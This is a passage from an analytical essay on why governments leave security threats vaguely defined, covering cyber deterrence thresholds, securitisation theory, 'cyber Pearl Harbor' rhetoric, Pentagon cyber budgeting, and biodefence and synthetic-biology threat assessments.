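Critics say ambiguity sends a weak signal. Sen. Mike Rounds and his colleagues wrote to President Trump that a lack of "decisive and clearly articulated consequences" had been an "open invitation" to attackers (Office of Sen. Mike Rounds, *Bipartisan Senators*). Emily Harding of the think tank CSIS also told Congress that Washington has failed to establish deterrence in cyberspace (*U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity*).

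The senators' phrase combines two separate complaints, that consequences are unclear and that they are not decisive. A state can keep its threshold for punishment secret and still make clear that it is willing to punish. Painter, who defended ambiguity about the threshold, also saw a benefit in "the bad guys knowing what we can do to some extent". If attackers have seen earlier attacks go unpunished, publishing a definition would do little to deter them.

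A stronger version of the objection is that an adversary may cross a hidden line by accident. The Department of Defense acknowledged in 2011 that speed and anonymity make misinterpretation more likely in cyberspace, and it argued that greater transparency about doctrine and command would reduce the risk of escalation. In the same report, it declined to define an act of war. These positions are compatible, since a state can explain how it makes decisions without saying what it will decide, but an adversary trying to avoid a war would presumably want to know both.

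Rounds had a more practical aim, which was to give the armed forces guidance in advance "so they don't have to wake the president in the middle of the night", as he told SC Media. An attack could happen "within milliseconds", he said in SDPB's *Rounds Proposes Cyber War Act*. Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had told him at a hearing that clear definitions would be "extremely helpful".

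The reply is that planners need a definition but the public doesn't have to see it. PPD-20's secret rule for acting without the President worked this way. This is a good answer for military commanders but a less good one for a power company, or for a small ally deciding how much to spend on its own defences, because neither can plan around a document it isn't allowed to read.

Finally, officials may call their vagueness strategic when they have failed to decide. In September 2016 Senator John McCain told Lettre and Admiral Mike Rogers, then director of the National Security Agency, that the government needed a policy on how it would respond to an attack. "If you don't act, I guarantee you Congress will act," he said, according to Nextgov's *McCain to White House* (2016). Almost ten years later, on a panel with Nakasone, Rogers still wanted Congress to set thresholds. *Only Trump can decide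 when cyberwar turns into real war* (Lyons, 2026) reports that he favoured a "series of minimums", such as loss of life, while Nakasone wanted no defined line. But the former directors on the panel agreed that the United States still lacked a firm strategy for deterring foreign hackers, according to Defense One's *Ex-NSA leaders say Americans are becoming 'numb' to cyber threats* (2026).

The 2016 testimony supports both readings. In June, Atkin described the definition as unfinished, but three weeks later Painter described a deliberate policy that he said had good reasons behind it. The factors had changed little since Koh listed them in 2012, which suggests a settled approach. Representative Robin Kelly expected a classified briefing to show members of Congress "where that line is", but there may be no secret line to reveal if the line is whatever the President says it is.

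Whether the defender has hidden a threshold or never chosen one hardly matters for deterrence, because the attacker in the worked example responds to its own beliefs about the line. But it matters a great deal for explaining the vagueness. If the defender never chose a threshold, the vagueness exists because officials failed to agree, and deterrence is a justification they found afterwards.

Even where the ambiguity is deliberate, this explanation accounts for only some kinds of vagueness. Ambiguity makes sense in thresholds for using force, whether against hackers or a rival's AI project, but not in the duties a state places on its own companies. A government gains nothing, for example, by leaving a hospital unsure when it must report a breach.

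## Third explanation: vagueness serves agencies, budgets and coalitions

Defining a threat vaguely may help people who work for the state even if it does not help the state as a whole. When a threat is defined broadly, many offices have a reason to ask for money and staff, and politicians who want different things can support the same programme. Some critics believe officials keep threats vague for these reasons. But the vagueness may be unplanned, and broad labels may last because they attract more supporters than narrow ones.

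### How an issue becomes a security threat

The Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, developed the best-known theory of how a danger gains this kind of support. They use the word securitisation for the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. It has four steps:

1. A speaker with some authority on security, such as a defence minister, warns of a grave and urgent danger.
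2. The speaker names something whose survival is at stake. This is usually the state or the nation, but it could be the economy or the character of a society.
3. An audience whose support the speaker needs accepts the warning.
4. The audience then tolerates measures that would normally break the rules.

Suppose the minister in the cable example tells parliament that underwater drones threaten the nation's survival. If parliament then lets the navy board foreign survey ships without the usual legal authority, the minister has securitised the cables. If members reply that this is a matter for the cable companies and their insurers, the attempt has failed. In both cases, the minister never had to explain what counts as a cable incident. An agency can therefore gain new powers to counter a threat before anyone has defined it.

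Threat inflation means describing a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. Securitisation is different because it doesn't require exaggeration, so the minister might be right about the drones.

The Copenhagen School's main book, published in 1998, mentioned the Pentagon's warnings about hackers but gave cyber no category of its own, on the grounds that it had no cascading effects on other security issues. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009) argued in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* that this judgement was out of date. By then the United States had adopted a national strategy for cyberspace, and NATO was backing a cyber defence centre in Estonia. Hansen and Nissenbaum described cyber security as "computer security" plus securitisation. Most computer scientists had focused on writing sound programs and keeping intruders out. Computer security became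 a national security issue when people argued that a broken network could also break the economy or the state.

An American scientific board made this argument in its 1991 report *Computers at Risk*. The board warned that tomorrow's terrorist might do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". No major attack had happened yet, but the board saw "reason to believe that our luck will soon run out".

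Hansen and Nissenbaum found that warnings about cyberspace tend to describe a chain of disasters, running from one damaged network to failed banks and cities without power. Nothing on that scale had happened before, whereas nuclear strategists could point to Hiroshima. Speakers make the chain plausible by linking it to ordinary life. Someone who has suffered credit card fraud will find it easier to imagine Russians looting Western banks, a scenario in a 1996 exercise by the think tank RAND. Because the subject is technical, experts can present their warnings as neutral, which discourages political argument about them.

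The response to the 2007 cyber attacks on Estonia shows that a threat label can win institutional support without a clear definition, but may not secure a military commitment. One Estonian official called the attacks "a kind of terrorism", and the *New York Times* wrote of the first real war in cyberspace. Over the next year NATO adopted a cyber defence policy, set up an authority to manage it and supported the new centre in Tallinn. But Estonia could not persuade its allies that the attacks should trigger Article 5, and its defence minister complained that NATO did not define cyber attacks as clear military action. Nobody had traced the attacks to the Russian government, and they had not damaged the systems that run electricity or traffic. NATO could support a research centre without deciding what counted as an armed attack, but it had to decide that before it could go to an ally's defence.

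### How cyber reached the American agenda

Myriam Dunn Cavelty's *Cyber-Security and Threat Politics* (2008) studies how cyber threats became a political issue in Washington. It relies mainly on the concept of a threat frame, a shared interpretation of what counts as a threat, how to respond to it and who is responsible. According to a review by the Internet Governance Project (2010), an internet policy research group, the book traces the debate back to the mid-1980s and describes factions of security professionals competing to define the threat as part of their turf wars.

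The frame in the 1997 commission's report prevailed. It combined terrorism, critical infrastructure and computer attacks, which had until then been "floating around in the security debate" as separate issues, so people who had worried about any one of them could support the whole. Dunn Cavelty calls the result "very vague" about both who poses the threat and what is under threat. The frame could also expand, because officials can always add to the list of critical infrastructure, as they did with the election system in 2017.

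This history doesn't fit the four steps neatly. Muller (2024) notes in *Cybersecurity in practice* that Dunn Cavelty's work showed cyber security does not rest on a single speech. It developed through years of reports, exercises and hearings, and many of the speakers were also one another's audience.

Defining a threat broadly gives many agencies a role. An intrusion into a bank's computers might be crime, espionage, terrorism or the start of a war, and until somebody decides which, the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and the armed forces can all claim an interest. A broad definition can bring in companies too. Hansen and Nissenbaum point out that warnings about cyber threats strengthened businesses' calls for tougher action on intellectual property and online anonymity, while the government could share the cost of security with the private sector.

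Legislators can vote for more cyber security without agreeing on which threats it should counter. In CIRCIA, for example, Congress left CISA to define which incidents companies must report. Putting the definition in the bill might have lost votes, though Congress may equally have thought that CISA would write a better one.

A vague warning is also very hard to refute. Dunn Cavelty argues that the case for acting now against many new threats rests mainly on anticipated disaster rather than past experience. The board that in 1991 had expected luck to run out issued another report in 2002, subtitled *Pay Now or Pay Later*. A year later President Bush's cyberspace strategy acknowledged that no large-scale attack had taken place but advised against being "too sanguine". None of these warnings gave a date, so years without a major attack did not contradict them.

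Events can still appear to confirm such a warning. In May 2021 criminals used ransomware to attack the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, and the shutdown disrupted American fuel supplies. Rivero's *Stop waiting for a "cyber Pearl Harbor"* reports that the lead article in a US Army journal declared that cybersecurity's "Pearl Harbor moment" had arrived.

### "Cyber Pearl Harbor", 1991 to 2016

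By then the Pearl Harbor comparison was thirty years old. The security writer Winn Schwartau coined "Electronic Pearl Harbor" while testifying to Congress in 1991, according to his profile in the Journal of Information Warfare. The best-known version came from Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, who in 2012 described enemies derailing trains, contaminating water supplies and shutting down the power grid. There were early sceptics. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, called the government's evidence "shaky at best".

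In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Lawson and Middleton (2019) used rhetorical and content analysis to trace the phrase through 25 years of American public debate, from its first appearance until just before Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. They found that government officials did most to spread the idea and that the news media passed it on uncritically. The claims often lacked evidence and often did not make clear who would carry out the attack.

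The meaning of the phrase, however, hardly changed. It nearly always referred to catastrophic physical damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. Officials were therefore fairly definite about the harm but vague about who would attack and how likely an attack was. This is probably why such warnings are persuasive, since an audience can picture a derailed train without knowing who derailed it. But this vagueness is narrower than the kind Dunn Cavelty found in the official frame, and a vivid picture of one danger can distract people from others.

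In the Russian operation of 2016, hackers stole and leaked Democratic Party emails, while the trains and power stations that were the expected targets kept running. James Lewis of CSIS argued that by concentrating on infrastructure the United States had built "a cyber Maginot Line that our opponents easily move around", a reference to the French fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940. Expectations had also been wrong in 2001, when, as the national security official Marcus Sachs recalled, people in the federal government were "very shocked" that the September 11 attack had not come from cyberspace.

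The phrase did not mislead everyone. Lawson and Middleton note in C4ISRNET that James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress only months before the Russian operation that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat. Their study shows who used the metaphor, but it is weaker evidence that the metaphor caused the government to miss what Russia was doing, and it cannot establish why officials kept using it.

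Panetta said in 2021 that phrases like "cyber Pearl Harbor" were "a club across the head" for people who won't pay attention, according to CyberScoop's *What gets lost in 'cyber Pearl Harbor'-style rhetoric*. Shortly before his 2012 speech, hackers had wiped or destroyed more than 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and he thought too few Americans were worried. CyberScoop adds that officials have also used such phrases to win funding from Congress. A frightened official could have given the same speech as one who wanted a bigger budget. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the talk of war did harm whatever the speaker's motive, because it left ordinary organisations feeling helpless.

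### The Pentagon's missing total

Some critics are much less charitable about motive. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2012) compares warnings about cyber threats with those about Iraq before 2003 and with the "bomber gap" of the 1950s, the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range bombers. Summarizing their argument on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2011), Brito and Watkins reported "very little verifiable evidence" for the claimed threats. They also described an emerging "cyber-industrial complex", whose companies may drum up demand for the security they sell.

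This explanation would have been hard to test by tracking spending in 2011. *Defense Department Cyber Efforts* (2011), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found that the Pentagon could not produce a full estimate of its own cyber budget. In February and March of that year, the department gave Congress three different totals for fiscal year 2012.

| Total | Date | What it covered |
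|---|---|---|
| $2.3 billion | February | Mainly unclassified programmes to protect information, plus Cyber Command's operations |
| $2.8 billion | March | A wider set of protective programmes, some of them classified, but nothing for Cyber Command |
| $3.2 billion | March | Everything in the $2.8 billion, plus Cyber Command, a cyber crime centre and scientific research |

None of the totals fully covered what the Pentagon called full-spectrum operations, which include defending one's own networks, attacking other people's and spying through them. The money for attack and spying was mostly in classified intelligence budgets.

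The individual services' figures were even less consistent. The Navy gave GAO an estimate of $3.5 billion, which was more than the largest total for the whole department, even though it left out full-spectrum operations. The Air Force's estimate was about $1.5 billion, but it had separately requested $4.6 billion for cybersecurity, according to Nextgov's *Auditors* (2011). The department raised its total to $3.2 billion after Nextgov asked about the discrepancy. A Pentagon spokesperson eventually explained that the Air Force had included "things" that people do not typically consider cybersecurity.

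GAO blamed the confusion partly on the lack of agreed definitions for budgeting and partly on the lack of any office or method for adding up the figures, and it recommended fixing both. According to GAO's follow-up, the Pentagon had written definitions into its financial regulations by November 2012 and then produced a single estimate of $4.7 billion for fiscal year 2014. That figure covered the whole department, including offensive operations and military intelligence, and was only slightly more than the Air Force alone had requested two years earlier.

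Nothing in the audit shows that anyone deliberately exploited the vague label, although the Air Force's "things" are consistent with that explanation. When Congress is worried about cyber attacks, an office has a reason to call its existing radios and servers cyber spending. But much of the audit suggests that the vagueness simply got in the way. Service officials told GAO that better definitions would make their job easier. Cyber Command was still being set up while the department prepared its budget, and many programmes had both cyber and non-cyber parts. GAO recognised that such gaps can occur in newly emerging mission areas. After GAO complained, the department produced the definitions in about sixteen months, which an organisation that depended on vagueness would probably not have done.

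The missing definitions also concerned the Pentagon's own activities, not the threat. An agency could know exactly what it spends on cyber defence and still be vague about what it is defending against, so the case tests only part of the political explanation. It does show that vagueness can benefit an agency without anyone having chosen it, since a member of Congress who wanted to cut the cyber budget in 2011 could not have found out how large it was.

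### Motives, turf and warnings that came partly true

Self-interest is much easier to allege than to prove. Almost anyone who knows enough to warn about a threat works for an organisation that would gain from the warning, so that interest alone is weak evidence of motive. Critics have commitments too. Technology Liberation Front, for example, is a blog that generally opposes government regulation of the internet. Better evidence would be a record of officials rejecting a workable definition because they would lose money or authority under it. GAO reported no such case. CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply from Princeton's technology policy centre, agreed that threat inflation deserved debate but rejected Brito and Watkins's conclusions.

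Hansen and Nissenbaum raise a more basic difficulty with the charge. Buzan had defined an extreme form of securitisation partly by its tendency to exaggerate threats, and they removed the word "exaggerate" from his definition. They argue that calling a warning exaggerated requires knowing how large the real threat is, and that people tend to use the word for warnings that have failed to persuade. This objection may go too far, since critics can compare a claim with the evidence offered for it without knowing the true size of the danger. But when a warning is vague, neither its critics nor the people who issued it can measure the threat, because nobody has defined it.

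Agencies also have reasons to want precision. An agency that expects to win a dispute over responsibilities will want them set out in writing, as in PPD-41's division of roles. The new cyber budget followed a similar division, with the Pentagon reporting the money it controlled and leaving the Director of National Intelligence to report the rest. People who have to stop particular intrusions also need precise categories. In 2010 the defence company Lockheed Martin published the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an attack into stages so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it, and Muller found that governments and security firms had adopted it widely. Vagueness may be most useful while a coalition is forming, and much less useful once its members have to divide the money and do the work.

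Finally, some of the warnings that looked inflated came partly true. The scenarios of the 1990s included attacks on power grids, like the one Ukraine suffered in 2015. The Colonial Pipeline attack also hit critical infrastructure, although the attackers wanted money. Neither attack paralysed a nation, as Panetta's speech had warned, and a warning may have gone beyond the evidence available at the time even if something similar happens later. But officials who had invented the danger to protect their budgets would have been unlikely to identify the targets so well.

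## Fourth explanation: institutions see new threats through old categories

A threat definition can stay vague even if nobody intends it or benefits from it. People in a large institution tend to put a new danger in an existing category and assign it to the staff who handle that category. Those staff gather the kind of information they know how to gather. If a good definition depends on other information, nobody collects it, and the gap is easy to miss because everyone is busy.

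Suppose the ministry in the cable example gives the problem to a naval branch that has spent forty years listening for submarines. Its officers will probably define a cable incident by the sound of an underwater vehicle, because they have the equipment and training to detect it. A trawler that cuts the cable by dragging its anchor would fall outside the definition, even though nobody decided to exclude trawlers.

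### Organisational frames

An organisational frame is an institution's settled way of understanding problems, which determines what it measures and what it overlooks. Lynn Eden developed the idea in her book *Whole World on Fire* to explain why American military planners counted the blast damage from nuclear weapons but left out the fires. *The Shaping of United States Biodefense Posture* (Lewis, 2015) summarises her answer. In the Second World War, American air commanders relied on precision bombing by day with conventional explosives, so their analysts learned a great deal about blast. The same analysts later took the lead in estimating nuclear damage and, without clear instructions on what to include, continued with what they knew. (The British had different experience to draw on, having bombed at night and relied partly on incendiaries.) Eden argues that the American estimates vastly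 understated what a nuclear war would destroy.

Smith (2014) applies the idea to germ warfare in *Frank L. Smith III's American Biodefense*, a short summary of his book. He argues that armed forces understand weapons mainly through projectiles and explosives. They are very good at problems of that kind. A biological weapon causes disease, which appears later and looks nothing like a blast injury. Smith says the US military neglected almost every aspect of biological defence from the Second World War until the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In the 1990s the Pentagon planned to vaccinate its entire force against anthrax, but it ran short of vaccine and cut the plan back to troops in the Persian Gulf and Korea, and then to the Gulf alone.

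Smith also blames labels. Officers grouped biological weapons with chemical and nuclear ones as "weapons of mass destruction", assumed that biological weapons behaved like chemical ones, and mistook experience with chemicals for expertise in biology. A label like this lets people acknowledge that something doesn't fit their usual pattern and then stop thinking about it.

Lewis, an army officer who taught biodefence, argues that chemical weapons shaped the US military's approach to biological weapons more than explosives did. The US Army created a service for chemical weapons in the First World War, and it worked on nothing else for about twenty years before taking on biological weapons as well. Lewis compares the chemical explanation with two others. If the government had weighed the dangers rationally, its effort would have risen and fallen with the threat. If agencies had been fighting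 over bureaucratic territory, they would have built a patchwork of competing programmes. If they had been working within a chemical frame, their biological equipment and training would have resembled the chemical versions even where the weapons differed. Lewis finds some evidence of all three but concludes that the chemical frame had the most influence.

In fiscal year 2010 the United States fielded 25,454 detectors for chemical agents, 843 combined systems and 40 detectors for biological agents alone. Simulations for one of the biological systems predicted up to a hundred false alarms a day, and commanders often switched such systems off. But the technical reviews that Lewis cites suggest that biological agents are harder to detect, which alone could explain these numbers.

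Smith's history has weaknesses too. In the Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), the biosecurity specialist Kavita Berger objects that Smith inferred the motives of Cold War officials from documents without checking his inferences with people who were there. Smith also writes that Washington knew of the Soviet biological weapons programme throughout the Cold War, while other historians find that it knew very little before a Soviet scientist defected in 1989. If they are right, some of the neglect was due to ignorance. Ignorance is a poorer explanation for neglect after the 1991 Gulf War, which exposed the gap in biological detection. Government auditors found in 1996 that units due for early deployment still had the same problems.

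### Five "myths" about synthetic biology

Many institutions can also develop the same view of a threat at once. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) identify five assumptions that recurred when scientists and officials discussed the dangers of synthetic biology. They accept that there is a threat. They call the assumptions myths because people repeated them as though they needed no evidence, not to say that they are false.

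| "Myth" | What Jefferson and colleagues reply |
|---|---|
| Synthetic biology is deskilling biology, which makes it easier for terrorists to exploit | Professional laboratories still struggle at every stage, and standard parts do not remove the need for expertise and teamwork |
| It has produced a do-it-yourself biology movement that could supply terrorists with knowledge and tools | Amateurs find even basic tasks hard, and the more advanced work mostly comes from trained biologists |
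| Cheaper DNA synthesis makes it easier for terrorists to create dangerous agents | Buying DNA is only an early step, and a complete genome is not yet a working virus |
| Someone could use it to design radically new pathogens | In the two experiments that people cite most, the researchers did not design the result, and improving one trait often weakens another |
| Terrorists want biological weapons that cause mass casualties | The three confirmed attempts to use them on people were small, and a pathogen is not a weapon |

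Much of their evidence comes from watching beginners. In iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer living cells, one student who had hoped to learn laboratory work gave up after a few weeks because there was no time to master the basics. Hobbyists in Manchester found that the hardest part of one routine procedure was handling the pipette, which the more experienced members said had taken weeks to learn. A synthetic biologist at a workshop the researchers held compared the field to aviation, where engineers build aircraft from well-understood parts but very few people in the street could build and fly one.

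The reply to the fifth myth is less convincing than the others. One of the three attempts was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with a well-equipped laboratory, which sprayed probably very large quantities of anthrax culture from a Tokyo rooftop and made nobody ill. Jefferson and colleagues count this among attacks meant to cause panic and disruption rather than many deaths. The attack's failure is good evidence that such weapons are hard to make, but it does little to show that the cult's aims were modest.

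### Uncomfortable knowledge

*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, by the same three researchers, examines why these assumptions survived even though evidence against them was available. It draws on the social scientist Steve Rayner, who argued that institutions need a simplified picture of the world in order to act at all. To protect that picture, they exclude knowledge that would disrupt it, often without realising they are doing so. Rayner called what they exclude "uncomfortable knowledge". People elsewhere in society have this knowledge, but the institution doesn't acknowledge it.

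The researchers identify three bodies of such knowledge, one of which concerns tacit knowledge, or skill gained through practice. The sociologist Harry Collins divides it into kinds that differ in how easily they spread. People could write some of it down but haven't. Some is physical skill, such as using a pipette, which a beginner has to learn by repetition or from a teacher. Some belongs to a team whose members have learned to combine their different specialities. A threat assessment that considers only published papers and materials leaves all of this out.

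Studies of the American, Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes found that research, production and testing each needed different people and a different organisation, and that a success at one stage could fail at the next. Policy discussions tend instead to assume a linear model of innovation, in which a discovery moves smoothly from the laboratory through development to use. If the studies are right, it makes little sense to ask whether a single piece of research is dangerous without asking who could carry out the other stages.

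The researchers also draw on work showing that danger depends on context, which makes it hard to draw up a list of dangerous research. Sorting people into safe and dangerous is no easier. Much of the discussion was about keeping outsiders away from legitimate laboratories, but investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters, one of the few real bioterrorist attacks, to Bruce Ivins, a biologist who worked for the Department of Defense.

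The evidence for this comes mainly from participant observation. The researchers took part in scientific and policy meetings for years and noted how people argued. They also reviewed writing on synthetic biology and biosecurity since 1999 and reported that none of the most influential reports used the phrase "tacit knowledge". But many of the meetings were private, so readers cannot check what was said, and the researchers used documents mostly to confirm ideas they had already formed. They also had a position of their own in the debate. As an illustration, they note that a 2006 article by the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker that ignored tacit knowledge had 96 citations, while a 2011 one that discussed it had five. But the first had about five more years to be cited.

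Their workshop in London in February 2014 produced better evidence. Some synthetic biologists there said that engineering methods would remove the need for craft skills, which had held back earlier weapons programmes. Security experts found this alarming, but other synthetic biologists replied that "deskilling" only meant making the work more systematic, and that it would still take large teams and expensive equipment. The word had at least two meanings, the threat depended on which was meant, and speakers could choose whichever suited the occasion.

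This explanation is close to the argument that vagueness serves agencies and coalitions. Promoters of synthetic biology gained when it sounded powerful, and biosecurity offices gained when it sounded dangerous. A senior health official at the Department of Homeland Security joked that people in his job were "paid to be paranoid". The two explanations differ over whether officials believe what they say. An official who inflates a threat to protect a budget knows that it is exaggerated, while one who sees the threat through an old category would say the same in private as in public. Researchers can seldom tell from meetings and documents which kind of official is speaking.

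### What intelligence analysts counted

In 2013, the CIA's own journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published a similar criticism of intelligence work. In *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, Vogel argues that assessments of biological weapons had concentrated on what analysts could most easily track: published data, materials, equipment, prices and the global spread of the industry. All of these were growing, so the threat appeared to rise steeply. Analysts gave little attention to know-how, to the work needed to repeat an experiment in a new place, or to the fact that well-funded drug companies also struggled to turn discoveries into products. The case studies she cites suggest that a biotechnology innovation typically takes about 35 years to mature.

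One of Vogel's examples is the poliovirus that researchers in New York State made from commercially available materials in 2002. Many people took the published paper as proof that anyone could do the same. Vogel found that success had depended on one ingredient, which the team had to prepare itself and judged ready partly by how it looked. Others who had the written instructions and free access to the materials, but not this skill, failed to repeat the work.

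When officials tried to improve their assessments, they recruited more scientists, the kind of experts they already had. The Defense Intelligence Agency set up a scientific advisory group in 1998, and the wider intelligence community got a Biological Sciences Experts Group in 2006. Vogel found no indication that the later group included historians or social scientists, even though it hired its members through a programme originally designed to bring social scientists into the CIA. She recommends mixed teams, and "red teams" of outsiders to challenge the technical view.

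Her evidence is public, so there may have been classified work she could not see. She also recommends that the agencies hire people from her own field. And an intelligence service that publishes such a critique for its own analysts is at least somewhat open to it.

### Genome editing in the 2016 threat assessment

Three years later the US intelligence community faced a new technique of this kind, CRISPR. It uses a short strand of RNA to guide an enzyme that cuts an organism's DNA at a chosen place, and it was faster and cheaper than earlier methods of editing genes. In February 2016 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, listed genome editing under weapons of mass destruction in his annual threat assessment for Congress. *Anticipating emerging biotechnology threats* (Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2018) quotes his warning that, because the technology was cheap, widespread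 and developing quickly, its "deliberate or unintentional misuse" might have "far-reaching economic and national security implications".

This wording leaves most of the four questions unanswered:

1. The act is "misuse", which may be deliberate or accidental. Nothing separates misuse from use.
2. The threshold is "far-reaching" implications, which may be purely economic.
3. Nobody has the job of deciding whether a case qualifies.
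4. Nothing follows if it does.

Suppose a company releases insects carrying an edited gene that is meant to spread through the wild population, and they ruin the harvest in a neighbouring country. An official who relies on the sentence would probably count this as the threat, since it is an accident with far-reaching economic effects, but one who relies on the heading would not, because nobody has made a weapon.

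An annual threat assessment is a warning, so it would be unfair to expect it to set out duties. The heading is harder to defend, because it grouped a laboratory technique with finished weapons without addressing how anyone would turn one into the other. The frame explanation would predict this grouping, although the drafters may simply have had nowhere better to put the technique. But by 2018 Vogel had spoken to a group of senior American intelligence analysts who doubted that CRISPR posed a near-term weapons threat, particularly in the hands of terrorists.

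Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley give reasons for such doubts. CRISPR often makes unwanted changes elsewhere in the genome. Software for predicting these errors misses many of them, and a remedy that works in one kind of cell may fail in another. Many researchers order CRISPR materials but few publish results, and those near the leading centres in California and Massachusetts do better. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley take this as a sign that the work depends on tacit knowledge, though those centres also attract money and talent.

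Repeating other people's experiments is difficult too. Two cancer laboratories could not reproduce each other's results even after agreeing on the same equipment and methods. The scientists had to work side by side to discover that one group stirred its cells gently while the other shook them hard. The case of NgAgo, an enzyme that a Chinese laboratory announced in 2016 as a rival to CRISPR, is harder to interpret. Only 9 of 105 researchers who answered an online survey could get it to work, and its discoverers withdrew their paper the next year. Those failures may show how much depends on local skill, or the enzyme may simply not have worked.

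Even a successful edit would not be a weapon, because a weapons programme also has to produce, preserve and deliver the organism. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describe a Soviet attempt to make the bacterium that causes tularaemia resistant to antibiotics, in which the altered strains became less harmful. But Jefferson and colleagues report that the Soviet scientists eventually made a resistant strain that kept its harmful properties. The barriers therefore delayed this large state programme but did not stop it.

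### Is the skill barrier falling?

The obvious reply to all these critics is that deskilling is real, and that they have mistaken a temporary limit of the technology for a permanent one. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye described synthetic biology as a "well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* reproduces a 2014 Twitter argument about this between Claire Marris and Drew Endy, one of the field's founders. Endy asked what fraction of iGEM's student teams could reconstruct a dangerous virus if the rules allowed it. Marris said none. Endy called this wishful thinking and pointed to a decade of falling costs and more reliable parts, and the exchange ended there.

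Eden asked a similar question two years later in her introduction to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a discussion of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on the obstacles to making biological weapons. She wondered whether the book's claims about tacit knowledge would hold for CRISPR, and thought the way to find out was to establish exactly when such knowledge is needed.

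AI has made the question more pressing. A beginner can now describe a failed experiment to a language model at any hour and get a plausible diagnosis, which used to require an experienced colleague. This probably helps most with knowledge that people could have written down but never did, and least with manual skill. The trials of 2025 and early 2026 broadly fit that pattern. Novices with a language model did far better than novices without one on written and computer-based biology problems, but the benefit at the laboratory bench was smaller and less certain. The models seemed to help with some individual laboratory steps but did not clearly increase the number of novices who completed a whole sequence of tasks. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so these trials are a poor guide to how much help a novice could get at the end of 2026.

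The trials measure what people can actually do with the materials and instructions they have, which Vogel said assessments left out. A threat definition could base a threshold on such results, which it could not do with the price of DNA. For example, it could specify how much more often novices must succeed with a model's help before officials treat the model as dangerous.

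## Cyber: did precision follow knowledge or the need to act?

If ignorance kept cyber threats vague, each gain in precision should have come soon after someone learned something new about attacks or how to measure them. If the cause lay elsewhere, definitions should have appeared when officials needed them, even where the relevant facts had been available for years. The American record is full enough to check this for several definitions. It begins with a long period of warnings and hardly any definitions.

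### Warnings, 1984 to 1998

In September 1984 President Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications. NSDD-145 warned that foreign states were already extensively using technology to break into these systems, and that terrorists and criminals could do the same. Foreign hackers broke into Defense Department computers between April 1990 and May 1991, and GAO blamed poor password management and some administrators' lack of technical expertise. Officials in the early 1990s therefore had real intrusions to study, but no attacks on vital systems like those the 1997 commission would warn of.

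President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 in May 1998, seven months after the commission reported. It put lead departments in charge of working with industry to eliminate significant weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The directive was fairly clear about who had to do what, but its standard of success was only that any interruption should be "brief, infrequent, manageable, geographically isolated" and do the country minimal harm. A utility's engineers and a White House official could have disagreed about whether a four-hour blackout in Ohio was brief. The directive could have set a limit in hours without any new knowledge about computers.

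### What cyberspace includes

The armed forces were planning for operations in cyberspace before they had agreed on what it was. The table paraphrases four official definitions.

| Source | What cyberspace is |
|---|---|
| Joint doctrine on information operations, February 2006 | Digital information communicated over computer networks |
| National military strategy for cyberspace, December 2006 | A domain in which people use electronics and the electromagnetic spectrum to store, modify and exchange data through networked systems |
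| Memorandum from the Deputy Secretary of Defense, May 2008 | A global domain made up of linked information technology infrastructures, including the internet, telecommunications networks, computers, and embedded processors and controllers |
| Joint doctrine on cyberspace operations, February 2013 | The same, plus the data held on those infrastructures |

The December 2006 strategy describes a very broad activity. An officer could reasonably have counted jamming a ship's data link as an operation in cyberspace. The 2008 definition lists equipment instead and drops the electromagnetic spectrum. It includes embedded controllers, the small computers inside machines such as pumps and centrifuges. A controller that runs a water pump and sends no messages would hardly have fitted the February 2006 doctrine, but after May 2008 it was fairly clearly part of cyberspace.

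Data was the last element added to the definition of cyberspace. Suppose someone altered the blood types in a hospital's records without harming any machine. Under the 2008 wording, the records were stored in cyberspace but were arguably not part of it. The 2013 wording made clear that they were part of it.

Engineers had been putting controllers in industrial machinery for decades before 2008. In March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory provided fresh evidence of the danger by using software commands to make a large diesel generator shake itself apart. But according to GAO, the Pentagon adopted the new wording to match a cyber security directive that President Bush had signed four months earlier, in January 2008. The Idaho test may have influenced the people who drafted that directive.

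### A lexicon for cyber weapons

The most precise text of the period was *The Cyber Warfare Lexicon*, which appeared in January 2009. It came from US Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM), which led the Pentagon's cyber operations at the time. The lexicon began in a working group on munitions effectiveness manuals, which planners use to estimate what a weapon will do to a target. Staff at the command's network warfare headquarters later took over the lexicon.

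Precise terms had a practical purpose. Cyber attack technology had matured enough for planners to routinely consider using it in real operations. Developers, testers, planners, intelligence analysts, commanders and operators would all have to discuss the same weapon, and an operation could go wrong if they understood a word differently. The existing military vocabulary didn't help much because it described weapons as targeting equipment or people and causing damage.

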